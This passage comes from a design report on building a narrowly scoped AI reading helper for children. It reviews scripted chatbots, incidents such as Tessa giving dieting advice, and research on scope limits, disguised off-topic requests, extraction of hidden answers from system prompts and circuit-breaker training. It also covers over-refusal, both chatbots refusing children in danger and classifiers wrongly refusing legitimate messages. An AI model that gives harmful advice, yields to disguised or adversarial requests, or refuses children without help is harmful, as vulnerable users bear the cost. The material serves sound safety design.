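| Direct homework answers | Withhold until the child has made a real attempt; explain words at once | Ready answers reduce practice | Strong: randomised trial in a school |
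| Web access | Remove; use a checked library | Avoids material that nobody has reviewed | Weak: mainly reasoning |
| Image generation and photo uploads | Remove; draw diagrams from templates | Avoids sexualised images and private photographs | Strong for harm from image generators elsewhere; weak for uploads |
| Recognition of danger | Keep for every message, with prepared replies and a route to a person | Children will disclose things during exercises | Strong that products miss signs of danger; weak on which replies work best |

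## Fixing the limits in the interface and the script

Developers can enforce the helper's specification most firmly through its interface and script, because limits set there don't depend on a model following instructions. The child can send only what the developer has allowed for, and the product can show only what someone has approved.

Some designs fix only what the user can send or only what the product can show, and the strictest fix both.

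| Design | What the user can send | What the product can show | What people can check before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Menu or stored branching story | Taps on listed choices | Stored text | Every exchange |
| Branching story that a model writes live | Taps, and sometimes an opening premise | New text each time | Samples |
| Scripted chatbot, retrieval from approved text, or a model that picks among replies people wrote | Anything the user types | Stored text | Every reply, but not every pairing of message and reply |
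| Conversation in fixed stages, with a model writing the replies | Anything the user types | New text | The order of the stages and the instructions for each |
| Model suggests replies and a person sends them | Anything the user types | Whatever the person approves | Nothing in advance; the person checks each message |

### Counting the paths through a story

In a branching story, the reader sees a scene, picks one of several choices and sees the next scene. With three choices at each of six steps, there are 3⁶ = 729 complete paths. The number of scenes is higher because it includes the opening and everything in between:

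1 + 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 + 243 + 729 = 1,093

At 150 words a scene, that is about 164,000 words, or 14 hours of reading. An editor could finish in two days and would then know everything the story can show a child. If the branches never rejoin, only one series of choices leads to each scene, so the editor also reads each scene in the only context a child could see it in.

Longer stories soon become unmanageable. A ten-step story would have 88,573 scenes and take more than 1,100 hours to read. Writers can avoid this by letting branches rejoin. If the choices at each step lead to three short scenes and then to one shared scene, a six-step story needs only 25 scenes, although it still has 729 paths. The editor has far less to read but must consider how a reader could have reached each shared scene. For example, a cheerful line about the hero's brother may seem cruel to a reader who has just come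 from a scene where he drowned.

### Character.AI's Stories

Character.AI introduced Stories in November 2025, when it withdrew open-ended chat from under-18s. The user picks two or three characters and a genre, then writes a premise or lets the app generate one, according to Engadget's *Character.ai launches guided Stories format after banning teens from its chatbots*. The app tells the story in illustrated segments and stops often to let the user decide what happens next. Users can replay a story with different decisions and share their endings.

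In TechRadar's *Character.ai launches Stories to keep teens engaged*, the reviewer chose a ready-made template about a vampire princess who works in a magical café. The plot moved through fixed waypoints, with three choices at each. He found this a bit restrictive and thought Character.ai might need something between unrestricted chat and three options.

If Character.AI wrote the scenes beforehand, its staff could check them all, but it can't have done so for stories with a user's own premise. Engadget reports that AI guides the narrative, and TestingCatalog's *Character AI Stories beta introduces genre selection and path selection* says that an earlier test version generated two possible continuations for the user to choose between. Whether the app writes one scene at a time or the whole story at once, nobody can read it before the teenager does. It is less clear whether the ready-made templates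 are written beforehand. Their fixed waypoints suggest that the company stores at least an outline, but a model may still write the text around it.

Stories therefore limits conversation more firmly than content. A teenager can no longer exchange hundreds of messages with a character, which was the main danger in the earlier product. But a teenager who can write a premise can ask for a story about a girl who stops eating, and the company then has to rely on the model and its filters. Checking 1,093 scenes once would not help much, because the model can write different scenes for the next reader who makes the same choices. In a post quoted by Dataconomy, the company called Stories "a guided way to create and explore fiction", which is a fair description but doesn't imply that anyone has read the fiction. KQED's *Your Chatbot Just Went Bankrupt. What Happens Now to Your User Data?* (2026) reports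 that the company has since filed for bankruptcy.

A developer can restore the guarantee by using the model only before release. The model drafts all the scenes, people read and correct them, and the product shows only the stored version. Users then can't write their own premise. That would be a real loss for teenagers who came to Character.AI to invent plots, but the reading helper's users need good passages more than new ones.

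### Stored answers to typed messages

A scripted chatbot lets users type but answers from stored text. Its developers list the things a user might mean, called intents, and give sample phrases for each. The software compares a new message with these intents and sends the reply attached to the best match. If nothing matches well enough, it sends a fallback message.

*Body Image and Eating Disorder Education Chatbot, JEM, in Australia and Canada* (Sharp, Marini and colleagues, 2026) evaluates a chatbot of this kind for people aged 13 and over. JEM's users can type or press buttons. It offers information and ten short exercises, such as mindful breathing, and each exercise follows a fixed sequence. When JEM can't match a message, it describes itself as "just a simple bot", points to its buttons and gives contacts for crisis services.

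Users rated their satisfaction at 76 out of 100 in Australia and 79 in Canada, and none reported an adverse event. But only 230 people completed the survey, while JEM had more than 8,000 sessions in the same periods, and people who disliked it probably left without answering. Users were also anonymous and nobody monitored the conversations, so the researchers could easily have missed someone who came to harm. Sessions averaged about six interactions in Australia and four in Canada, so JEM rarely has the long conversations in which general chatbots become less safe.

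Retrieval works similarly, except that the software searches a library of approved text for the most relevant passage. Many retrieval products then have a language model rewrite the passage as an answer, and the model can add a sentence that nobody approved. A developer who wants a firm limit has to show the passage unchanged. For example, if a child taps the word "harbour", the helper can display a stored definition.

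Even when people have approved every reply, the software can send one at the wrong moment. *The Challenges in Designing a Prevention Chatbot for Eating Disorders* (Chan, Fitzsimmons-Craft and colleagues, 2022) describes this problem in Tessa, a chatbot for women aged 18 to 30 at risk of an eating disorder. The researchers reviewed up to 52,129 messages from 2,409 users. Tessa asked one user what made her feel good about herself, and the user wrote that she hated her appearance and had no friends. Tessa replied, "Keep on recognizing your great qualities!" Another user wrote that she had felt best about her body when she was underweight and could see her bones, and Tessa sent a prewritten reply praising her for remembering a confident moment.

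Tessa probably gave the first of these replies because it sent one standard reply whatever the user had written. *Ethical Challenges in AI Approaches to Eating Disorders* instead treats the reply as evidence that Tessa also used an AI algorithm and so was not truly rule-based. But Chan and colleagues used the algorithm as part of the solution, to detect whether a message was positive, negative or unsure and choose a suitable reply. They also replaced most instances of "Great!" and "Wonderful!" with neutral wording, which does less damage when the software has misunderstood.

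The team had made many such changes by 10 March 2020. In the 26,305 lines of user comments it reviewed from then on, it found only a few minor errors. The reviewers were checking their own work and had no set scoring rules, so they may have missed some. But reading the transcripts took no more than 60 hours over six months, which even a small developer could manage.

### Disclosures that a script misses

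In 2018 a BBC journalist messaged Wysa and Woebot, two therapy apps promoted to children in the UK, while posing as a child who was being sexually abused. Neither app suggested contacting the emergency services, according to CHOICE's *Should you trust an AI chatbot with your mental health?*. Mental Health Today's *Are chatbots really the answer for young people's mental health* reports that the investigation also found poor responses to children's disclosures of eating disorders and drug use.

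A script can respond only to what its software recognises, and children often don't use the words that adults expect. Software that looks for the word "abuse" will miss a girl who writes that she hates it when her uncle babysits. Adding more phrases helps, but nobody can list every way a child might describe abuse.

JEM offers crisis contacts whenever it fails to match a message, but if it wrongly matches a disclosure to a request for a breathing exercise, the user gets the exercise instead. JEM also has a "Get Urgent Help Now" button, which works regardless of how messages are matched, but the user has to realise that her situation is urgent. A product that accepts only taps needs such a button even more, because without one a child has no way to ask for help.

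*Co-design of a single session intervention chatbot for people on waitlists* describes ED ESSI, a scripted chatbot for people awaiting treatment for an eating disorder. Before the session, the chatbot explains that it isn't a person or a crisis service and that it can't alert anyone. If it detects a risk, it gives crisis contacts or ends the session. The helper should give a similarly honest warning. But a child who has just disclosed abuse may feel rejected if the session ends.

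A language model can recognise more of what children write, and under the helper's specification it already chooses among replies that specialists wrote. To enforce this, the software sends the model the child's message, the recent conversation and a numbered list of categories, and asks for a number. Ordinary code then looks up the stored reply. If the model returns anything other than a number on the list, the code shows a fallback reply with a way to reach a person. A child who talks the model out of its instructions can at worst get the wrong stored reply. With forty categories, the specialists have forty replies to read, and they should consider how each would affect a child who received it by mistake.

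The model will still miss some disclosures. Saha and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which the best moderation system missed roughly one in three risky interactions between young people and generative AI. The earlier estimate assumed the helper's detector would catch 18 of 20 disclosures a month. If it missed a third, it would miss about seven instead of two. The study covered more kinds of risk than disclosures, and newer models may do better, so the developer needs to test its own detector with the indirect language children use.

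### Conversations in fixed stages

Some products need a model to write replies because stored ones would be too limited. *ChaCha* (2023) presents a chatbot that encourages children to talk about events in their lives and how they felt. Families can find these conversations difficult while children are still learning to communicate. The developers first considered the usual method, which is to put all the instructions in one system prompt. Seo, Park and colleagues explain in *Towards Designing a Safe and Reliable LLM-driven Chatbot for Children* that this was unreliable and that the full instructions exceeded the model's input limit.

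ChaCha is a state machine, a program that is always in one of several stages and changes stage only when it meets a condition. The model receives instructions only for the current stage.

1. In Explore, ChaCha asks about the child's interests and then about a recent event.
2. In Label, it helps the child name the emotions involved and offers a list if she gets stuck.
3. If any of the emotions are negative, it moves to Find and discusses what might help next time. If all are positive, it moves to Record and encourages the child to write about the event in a diary.
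4. In Share, it asks whether the child has told her parents, and encourages her to if she hasn't. It then starts again with another event or ends the conversation.

After every message from the child, a model checks whether the conversation has met the goal of the current stage. If it hasn't, the program can add an instruction for the next reply, such as showing more empathy for the child's regret. Another check, called "Help", looks for signs that the child needs an adult and can stop the conversation at any stage.

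Before any child used ChaCha, the researchers simulated conversations with six fictional children, created with advice from a child psychiatrist on the team. One was a girl whose classmates bullied her, and another was a boy who was suicidal because of domestic violence and bullying. The psychiatrist reviewed the conversations, and the team concluded that "Help" worked as intended. Twenty children aged 8 to 12 then talked to ChaCha in a laboratory for up to 30 minutes each. ChaCha generally kept to its stages and achieved each stage's goal while the children talked about a range of events.

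The researchers believe the staged instructions helped significantly, but no group of children used a single-prompt version for comparison. The children also had no known mental-health problems, so the simulated conversations were the main test of the "Help" check.

ChaCha had the persona of a child the same age as its users, and the children saw it as a close friend. They were willing to share secrets they hadn't told their parents. Some asked it about itself, and it sometimes invented inconsistent answers because its instructions didn't cover this. The stages controlled the course of the conversation but did not prevent attachment, and the persona probably encouraged it. Seo and colleagues list overreliance among their concerns and want more attention to long-term use.

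The reading and mathematics helper can use stages for its hints and worked examples, without the persona. It can also enforce the stages more firmly than ChaCha, because ordinary code can check whether an answer such as 5/6 is right and decide whether to continue. ChaCha needs a model to judge whether a child has finished describing her feelings.

### How Tessa lost its script

A fixed script protects users only as long as nobody changes it. Sharp and colleagues report that the scripted version of Tessa reduced young women's concerns about weight and shape in a randomised trial. In 2022 Cass, the company that operated Tessa, added an "enhanced question and answer feature", which used generative AI to write new replies (Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023)).

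In May 2023 Sharon Maxwell, a consultant who had struggled with an eating disorder since childhood, asked the chatbot Tessa how it supported people with eating disorders. It soon advised her to lose one to two pounds a week and maintain a daily deficit of 500 to 1,000 calories. She sent screenshots to the National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), which had been promoting Tessa while preparing to close its helpline. NEDA took Tessa down in less than 24 hours, on 30 May. As far as Sharp and colleagues know, it has not returned to public use.

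Cass's chief executive told Michigan Public that the change was part of NEDA's contract, while NEDA's chief executive said Cass had never told the association about it. In October 2022, NEDA and Cass had already faced a complaint that Tessa was recommending "healthy" snacks in a way that encouraged dieting. Cass said this text was prewritten and had nothing to do with generative AI, but Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, who helped lead the team that built Tessa, denied her team had written it. Generative AI may therefore not explain all of Tessa's bad advice. But NEDA evidently didn't know which replies its users could receive, and it was offering a different product from the one the trial had tested.

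The helper's developer could prevent a similar change by keeping the list of approved replies in its own app. For every function that should use stored text, the app would display only replies on the list. An update from a supplier might then stop the helper from working, but it couldn't make those functions give diet advice. Any change to the list would need approval from a named person who had read the new text.

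### People in the conversation

Some newer products have people check or take over conversations. Common Sense Media tested five apps between January and April 2026 for *AI Mental Health Apps*, and psychiatrists at Stanford reviewed the transcripts. Common Sense Media rated Sonar and Alongside, which young people use through their schools, much safer than Wysa's consumer app.

With Sonar, young people text a human coach. The AI suggests replies and flags concerns, but a person sends every message. When researchers simulated crises, Sonar staff phoned the test account's emergency contact within 15 minutes of the first disclosure and told the young person they were doing so. This design makes a repeat of Tessa's failure less likely because a coach would have to approve the diet advice. But Common Sense Media warns that coaches may come to approve the AI's suggestions without enough thought.

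Alongside lets a chatbot talk to students directly, but switches to a structured procedure when it detects a serious risk. It then alerts school staff and tells the student that staff will see her answers to the structured questions but not the earlier chat. It also turns off the chat for students who send more than 60 messages in three hours. In the tests, a real person followed up each simulated crisis. But Alongside labelled at least one disclosure of suicidal thoughts "Risk Level: None", which a counsellor could easily have overlooked.

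In 2026 the consumer app from Wysa, one of the two apps in the BBC test eight years earlier, let teenagers leave its suicide-crisis pathway by saying once that they were not in danger, with no follow-up. The researchers attribute the difference between the apps to design choices rather than the underlying models. That is plausible, but Sonar and Alongside can also call on school staff and emergency contacts, so the ratings don't show how much a structured script contributes by itself.

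A small developer couldn't pay a person to send every message in 100,000 sessions a month, but it could have someone check the roughly 1,000 sessions that its detector flags. At three minutes each, that would take about 50 hours a month. Someone would need to be available whenever children use the helper, though, and evening and weekend cover would probably cost more than the checking.

### What trials of scripted chatbots can tell a developer

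Randomised trials show that a scripted chatbot can help people despite its limited conversation. Sharp and colleagues name two chatbots with positive results besides Tessa. Topity improved adolescents' body image, and ED ESSI reduced eating-disorder symptoms in adolescents and adults awaiting treatment. *The Effectiveness of a Chatbot Single-Session Intervention for People on Waitlists* reports the ED ESSI trial, which tested a single 30-minute session.

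These results concern only scripted chatbots, so they can't show whether a generative one would have helped more or caused more harm. A study could compare the two by giving two groups the same lessons, with scripted replies for one group and replies written by a model for the other. It would need to follow both groups for months, because early benefits may fade. In the largest study of Alongside, students' distress fell at first, but the improvement had disappeared after three months.

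The reading helper can probably use stored text for most of its work. Teachers can approve the passages and definitions and write hints for common mistakes, such as adding 1/2 and 1/3 to get 2/5. A child who makes an unusual mistake can get a worked example instead. But stored comments won't be much use to a child who has written her own sentence with the word "harbour" and wants to know whether it makes sense. The developer then has to choose between general feedback that may not fit her sentence and a model that writes new feedback for it.

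## Holding a general model to a narrow scope

Suppose the developer lets a language model comment on sentences children write themselves. A child submits, "The harbour was sad because the boats went home." The model can tell her whether the sentence makes sense, but it could also discuss her own sadness for an hour. The developer therefore needs it to comment on the sentence and decline almost everything else.

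### Five methods

The simplest method is a system prompt, such as "Say whether the sentence uses the word correctly, and decline every other request." The developer can write one in an afternoon and use it with any rented model. But the model receives the prompt as text alongside the child's messages, and sometimes follows the messages instead.

Supervised fine-tuning changes the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour. The developer collects requests the model should answer, each paired with a good answer, and requests it should decline, each paired with a refusal. Training on these pairs adjusts the parameters to make those replies more likely.

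Preference training uses pairs of replies to the same request. The developer marks a useful answer as better than a refusal when the request is in scope, and the refusal as better when it is out of scope. Training then makes the preferred reply more likely relative to the other.

An internal classifier, often called a probe, is a small program that checks whether a request is in scope without changing the model. The model's internal state consists of the long lists of numbers that its layers produce as it processes a message. The classifier learns from labelled examples which patterns in those numbers go with in-scope requests. When a message looks out of scope, the software shows a stored reply and the model doesn't write anything.

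The circuit-breaker method also uses the internal state, but it retrains the model. Researchers first developed it to stop models from answering dangerous requests. Let *f*_θ be the original model and *f*_θ+Δ the model after training, and let rep(·) be the internal state at a few chosen layers. For a request *x*_a that the model should accept, the first loss term (a quantity that training tries to make small) is

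L_a = ‖rep(*f*_θ(*x*_a)) − rep(*f*_θ+Δ(*x*_a))‖²

This is the squared distance between the old and new internal states. It is zero if training has changed nothing about how the model processes the request. For a request *x*_r that the model should reject, the second term is

L_r = max{0, cos(rep(*f*_θ(*x*_r)), rep(*f*_θ+Δ(*x*_r)))}

The cosine is 1 when the two internal states point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. This term therefore pushes the new state away from the old one until the cosine reaches 0, and then stops. Training minimises α(t)L_a + β(t)L_r, where the weights α and β change during training.

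A model trained this way often responds to rejected requests with gibberish, typically the same few characters repeated. A children's product would have to detect the gibberish and show a prewritten reply instead.

A developer who rents a model can always write a system prompt, and some providers also offer fine-tuning. Internal classifiers and circuit breakers need access to the model's internal state, so to use them a small developer would usually have to run an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download. Otherwise, the developer could use a guard model, which reads the message text instead.

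### The 2024 comparison

*Reducing the Scope of Language Models* (Yunis, Huo and colleagues, 2024) compared all five methods on small open-weight models. In one experiment, Mistral-7B was meant to do only six kinds of language task, including summarising articles and continuing stories. The examples of requests to refuse were all either mathematics word problems or questions asking for the result of a described function. The researchers then tried kinds of request from neither group, such as general questions and a request for a recipe.

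The table shows the percentage of requests each method refused. The last column comes from a second experiment with the two groups swapped, so the model was meant to handle mathematics and functions, and the refusal examples came from the six language tasks.

| Method | Wanted requests | Out of scope, familiar kind | Out of scope, unfamiliar kind | Unfamiliar kind, groups swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
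| System prompt | 10% | 70% | 42% | 28% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 1% | 95% | 28% | 52% |
| Preference training | 1% | 100% | 54% | 78% |
| Circuit breakers | 10% | 100% | 79% | 96% |
| Fine-tuning, then circuit breakers | 7% | 100% | 54% | 64% |
| Internal classifier | 19% | 100% | 91% | 93% |

If the first experiment's rates applied to a children's product that received 1,000 out-of-scope requests of an unfamiliar kind, the system prompt would let 580 through and the internal classifier would let 90 through. But the classifier would also refuse 190 of every 1,000 legitimate requests, such as a child's question about her sentence.

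Those wrong refusals matter more when most messages are in scope. If 9,500 of 10,000 messages concerned the exercise, the classifier would correctly refuse 455 of the 500 off-topic messages but wrongly refuse 1,805 on-topic ones, so about four in five of its refusals would be mistakes. Fine-tuning would wrongly refuse only 95 messages but let 360 of the off-topic ones through.

The exact percentages deserve little weight. Yunis and colleagues report a spread of 23 percentage points around the circuit-breaker figure of 79%. When they swapped the groups, the classifier refused only 4% of wanted requests. Mistral-7B is also far weaker than current models. The comparison is more useful for showing how each method tends to fail.

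### Why fine-tuning fell behind

The fine-tuned model did worse on unfamiliar requests than the model with only a system prompt, at 28% against 42%, even though both had the same system prompt. It had learned to refuse mathematics and functions, but it usually answered requests for recipes because they look more like the writing tasks it had learned to answer. Training on narrow examples seems to have taught the model that "all other requests" meant only those two kinds.

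A children's product could easily repeat this mistake. If every refusal example concerns drugs, dieting or violence, the model may learn to filter out those subjects without learning to limit itself to the product's scope, and still talk freely about loneliness.

More varied refusal examples largely solve the problem. When Yunis and colleagues drew the examples from more kinds of task while keeping the total at 2,048, fine-tuned models became much better at refusing unfamiliar requests. Most of the methods worked quite well with as few as 128 examples, which a small developer could write in a few days. Circuit breakers worked better when the examples were narrow, but they were hard to tune, and small changes in training length could make a large difference. The researchers generally recommend starting with fine-tuning and an internal classifier.

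Fine-tuning and preference training mostly changed how the model internally processed the end of a request, whereas circuit breakers changed how it processed the whole request. Yunis and colleagues think this is why circuit breakers held up better when the researchers tried to get around the limits. None of the methods came close to perfect in those tests.

Developers can use a language model to produce varied training examples. *CantTalkAboutThis* (2024) describes a training set of on-topic conversations with off-topic messages, called distractors, inserted partway through. In one conversation, a chatbot has just booked a flight when the user asks how to get a pilot's licence. The question is harmless and loosely related to the conversation, so it teaches the model more about the limits of its scope than a question about bombs would.

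The helper's examples of out-of-scope messages could include a child asking for a joke, saying her hamster has died, or asking whether the helper gets lonely. These messages should appear at different points in an exercise and contain children's spelling mistakes. The set also needs legitimate requests that look out of scope, such as a practice sentence about a dead hamster, or the model will learn to refuse every sad sentence. Messages with signs of danger should be left out of the refusals because the helper has prepared replies for them.

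### Newer models and disguised requests

Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025), in *OffTopicEval*, tested much stronger models, but only with system prompts. They built 21 single-purpose assistants, including one for a bank and one for scheduling medical appointments. Each system prompt described the assistant's role, what it could and could not do, and how to decline, with examples. They tried these prompts on 20 open-weight models and six closed ones, which are available only through the companies that own them.

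Every assistant received 3,351 off-topic questions from a collection of exam questions. A language model then rewrote each question to look like part of the assistant's business while still asking for the same information. The table gives the English results for eight of the models.

| Model | Wanted questions answered | Plain off-topic questions refused | Disguised off-topic questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
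| Llama-3.3 (70B) | 99.6% | 69.7% | 4.2% |
| Qwen-3 (235B) | 99.1% | 99.3% | 28.7% |
| Mistral (24B) | 73.1% | 99.9% | 76.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 99.9% | 7.9% | 78.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 96.7% | 98.9% | 37.3% |
| GPT-5 | 99.1% | 98.4% | 63.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 99.8% | 95.1% | 95.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.8% | 99.9% | 99.2% |

The best models of 2025 could keep to a narrow scope with only a detailed system prompt. Of 1,000 disguised questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro would have answered about 8, GPT-5 about 370 and Llama-3.3 about 960. The cheaper models all did worse in some way, which is a problem for small developers who want to use them. Claude 3.5 Haiku refused most disguised questions but answered nearly all the plain ones, so developers can't assume that a model that passes the harder test will also pass the easier one.

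Most children won't disguise their requests on purpose, but some will do so by accident, as when a calculation about losing weight looks like schoolwork. The exam questions also differ from what children type, since none of them resembles a nine-year-old's remark about her best friend. A developer can use these results to choose which models to try, but not to predict how often a child will get off topic.

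Lei and colleagues also found that one failure can lead to others. They asked a human-resources assistant a disguised off-topic question that the model was likely to answer, then immediately asked another off-topic question. Llama-3.3's refusal rate fell from 99.6% to 53.0% for plain questions and from 68.9% to 2.8% for disguised ones. Refusal rates fell less for some other models, and Gemma-3 still refused nearly all the plain questions. The helper can reduce this risk by starting a new conversation for every exercise, which removes earlier mistakes from the model's input.

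Better prompting greatly helped some models. Lei and colleagues added a reminder after each user's message, telling the model to return to its system prompt before replying. This raised Llama-3.3's refusals of disguised questions from 4% to 85%, and it still answered 98% of the wanted ones. But the share of wanted questions that Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite answered fell from 97% to 57%. The drop was smaller when the prompt instead asked Flash-Lite to restate the question in its simplest form before replying. It then answered 82% of wanted questions and refused 71% of disguised ones. For GPT-5, either technique raised refusals of disguised questions from 63% to about 74%, with little loss of wanted answers. Both techniques take minutes to try, so the developer should test them and count how many wanted requests the model stops answering with each.

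### Training models to obey the system prompt

AI companies can also train a general model to give the system prompt more weight. OpenAI ranks instructions by source, from highest to lowest: the system message, the developer, the user, and text returned by tools such as search engines. The model should start with the replies that the highest-ranking instruction allows, then narrow them with each lower one. If a lower instruction would rule out every remaining reply, the model should ignore that instruction.

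In *IH-Challenge*, Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-5-Mini to follow this ranking more reliably. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries different replies and is trained to favor those that score highly. The tasks were simple, such as including the word "kiwi" in a reply, so that the only difficulty was obeying the rule when a user's message conflicted with it. A second model wrote those messages, tested them on the current version of GPT-5-Mini and revised them to make them harder to resist. A short program then checked whether the reply followed the rule. Some tasks looked forbidden but were allowed, and refusing them counted as a failure.

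The training raised the share of conflicts between system and user messages that the model resolved correctly from 84% to 95%. The model's success rate in resisting people who adapted their attempts to its replies rose from 63.8% to 88.2%. In an OpenAI test especially relevant to schoolwork, the system prompt contains the answer to a mathematics question, and the user tries to get it out of the model, which may give only hints. The model withheld the answer 96% of the time before the training and 99% after it. If thirty pupils each made ten such attempts, about 12 of the 300 attempts would have succeeded before the training and 3 after it. The helper mostly avoids this problem because it uses stored hints for mathematics, but the problem would arise every day with a tutor that writes its own hints.

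The training made the model slightly worse in ordinary conversations. Its win rate against an older OpenAI model fell from 71% to 66%, and a measure of how well its style suited users also fell. Guo and colleagues work at OpenAI and used some of the company's private tests, but they have published their training data, so others can repeat much of the work.

These results suggest that system prompts have become considerably more reliable since 2024. Newer models have replaced all the models tested and may do better still. A developer should therefore measure the rate for the model it plans to use rather than rely on the 42% from the 2024 comparison.

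### Where to draw the boundary

A product's scope is much easier to enforce against unrelated requests than against closely related ones. *SCOPE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested internal classifiers on requests at different distances from a product's subject. The main type of classifier refused 94% of banking requests when the product handled travel, but only 4% of out-of-scope banking requests when the product handled other, closely related banking requests. Other types of classifier reached at most 18% in the second case. The models were small and fairly old, but the pattern probably applies more widely, because closely related requests share most of their words and much of their meaning.

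Their method lets a developer decide in advance what share of legitimate messages it is willing to refuse. The classifier gives each message a score, which is higher the further out of scope the message looks. The developer scores *M* legitimate messages that weren't used to train the classifier, and sets the refusal threshold so that only a share ε of them exceeds it. The chance of refusing a future legitimate message is then at most ε + 1/(*M* + 1). With ε at 5% and 199 messages, the limit is 5.5%. This guarantee holds only if future messages resemble the ones used to set the threshold, and it doesn't cover how many out-of-scope messages get through.

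Children's messages could easily break that condition. Li and colleagues reworded 500 legitimate banking requests without changing what the customer wanted. Three types of classifier, which measure how far a message is from familiar ones, rejected between 73% and 100% of the reworded requests, while the main type rejected 13%. A classifier trained only on adults' tidy sentences might similarly reject a child's question such as "wot dus harber meen". The developer needs writing from real children, including its spelling mistakes, to train the classifier and set its threshold.

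Google uses internal classifiers in the public version of Gemini to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, not to keep a product on topic. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) explain in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that the classifiers need very little extra computation because the model has already computed its internal state. Classifiers trained on short messages did badly on very long ones, another example of classifiers performing poorly on material unlike their training examples. A new design and more varied training data helped.

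Kramár and colleagues got their best results by combining two classifiers. The one that uses less compute handles messages it scores very high or very low, and a language model handles the uncertain ones in between. The language model had to examine fewer than one message in ten, and the combination made fewer errors than either classifier alone. A small developer could do the same with a simple text classifier and a guard model, without access to a model's internal state.

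*RCSB PDB AI Help Desk* (2026) describes a working product that answers questions from scientists submitting protein structures to a public database. It combines a filter with a system prompt. The filter runs first and accepts greetings and questions about the submission process or related scientific methods, but rejects sales pitches and job applications. The system prompt then requires the model to admit when the documents it has found don't answer the question, and to direct the user to the support team. Accepting greetings is sensible in a product for children too, since there is no reason to refuse a child who types "hello".

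Combining layers improves protection less than multiplying their failure rates would suggest. If 9% of out-of-scope requests pass a classifier, 58% pass a system prompt, and the two fail independently, only about 5% would pass both. But a request that looks like schoolwork is likely to pass both, so the real figure would probably be higher. Each added layer also wrongly refuses some in-scope requests, which increases the total number of wrong refusals.

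These results favour giving the helper a boundary that is easy to recognise. "Comment on a sentence that contains the target word" is easier to enforce than "discuss feelings in stories but not the child's own feelings", which even a careful teacher might fail to follow. Where a fine distinction is unavoidable, the developer should rely on stored text or a person.

### When a refusal is the wrong answer

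The tests of scope described so far count refusing an out-of-scope request as a success. By that standard, a model that replied "I cannot answer that" to a girl who was afraid of her stepfather would get full marks. *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI* (Arif, Borah and Mihalcea, 2026) introduced KIDBench, a benchmark for ages 7 to 11 that gives such replies lower scores.

The researchers wrote 500 new questions based on public posts in which parents, teachers and childcare workers described children's questions. There were 50 in each of ten categories, ranging from self-harm and bullying to harmless curiosity about the sky. They put each question to 13 general models in three ways: with no sign that a child was asking, with wording that suggested a child, and with a system prompt giving the age range. Another language model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, scored the replies from 1 to 5 on safety,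 suitability for the child's age, emotional support, moral guidance and boundaries.

Without any sign that the user was a child, the models averaged between 2.74 and 3.31. When the system prompt gave the age range, they averaged between 3.87 and 4.98. That single sentence raised the scores by 1.67 points on average. The lower scores are partly an unfair measure of the models, which were given no reason to write for a nine-year-old, but they show what a child may get from a chatbot that responds to her as an adult.

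When no age was given, the most common faults were explanations that didn't suit a child and too little protective guidance. In the self-harm category, 83.8% of the replies refused without giving adequate guidance. Of 65 replies to questions in which a parent or relative might be the source of harm, about a quarter told the child to go to a parent or family member without qualification, and fewer than a third explicitly suggested an adult who was not involved. The helper must avoid this mistake with the stepfather, which is a good reason to keep its prepared replies for such cases.

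The researchers also ran conversations of five exchanges, with a language model playing the child. Several of the smaller models got worse as the conversation went on, mostly because they refused more and became less supportive. Telling them the child's age raised their scores but didn't significantly slow the decline.

### KIDLlama and KIDGuardLlama

Arif and colleagues then trained two models, both starting from Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model. KIDLlama answers children, and KIDGuardLlama scores answers.

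Six stronger models wrote replies for KIDLlama's training data and revised them over two rounds of criticism from DeepSeek. The researchers kept only replies that scored 5 on every measure, which left 22,097 examples for training and 600 for testing. They fine-tuned KIDLlama on the training examples and then used reinforcement learning, with KIDGuardLlama scoring each new reply and suggesting improvements.

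The table compares KIDLlama with its starting model and with Qwen-3.6-27B, the general model that scored highest once it knew the child's age.

| Model | No sign of a child | Wording suggests a child | Age in the system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.81 | 3.11 | 4.01 |
| Qwen-3.6-27B | 3.14 | 4.29 | 4.98 |
| KIDLlama | 4.92 | 5.00 | 4.95 |

KIDLlama's main advantage is that it writes for children without being prompted to. This would help a general-purpose chatbot a good deal if it has no information about who is using it. But the helper's developer already knows that its users are aged 9 to 12, and the larger general model scored just as well when the system prompt included the age.

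The scores are also partly circular, as Arif and colleagues acknowledge. DeepSeek selected KIDLlama's training examples, provided the judgments that KIDGuardLlama was trained to imitate, and then scored the finished model. KIDLlama may therefore have learned to give answers that DeepSeek scores highly, as well as how to talk to children. The researchers haven't checked DeepSeek's scores directly against experts' scores.

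Human judges preferred KIDLlama too, but by a smaller margin than its scores without a stated age would suggest. Three people each compared 90 pairs of replies from KIDLlama and Qwen. In the 270 judgments, they chose KIDLlama 162 times and Qwen 98 times, with 10 ties. In separate comparisons, a child psychologist and a second reviewer with training in psychology also preferred KIDLlama, finding it clearer and more empathetic. Both reviewers still wanted less "over-validation", which suggests that a model trained to support children can end up flattering them.

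KIDGuardLlama gave the same score as DeepSeek 79.7% of the time and came within one point 96.1% of the time. It can therefore replace the larger judge at lower cost, but it has the same weaknesses. A developer could use such a guard model to check replies before children see them, after testing it against the judgment of people who work with children. Arif and colleagues call both models research artefacts, so neither is ready to use in a product without further work.

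KIDLlama will talk to a child about sex, bullying or her parents' fights, and its makers trained it to handle these topics well, so it is not a limited product. It is a much better version of the filtered general model, and its results don't show whether a child should have open-ended chat with it. But the helper's developer could borrow the training method. Teachers could criticise a model's comments on several hundred practice sentences, the model could revise those comments, and the developer could fine-tune it on the ones the teachers approved.

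### Feedback on one sentence

The helper can give the model a much narrower task than any of these tests did. When a child submits her sentence about the sad harbour, the software first checks it for signs of danger, because a scope classifier that ran first might treat a disclosure as off topic. If it finds none, a second check decides whether the text is an attempt at the exercise. The model then receives only its instructions, the target word and the child's sentence, with no earlier conversation. It writes at most two short sentences, which a guard model checks before the child sees them.

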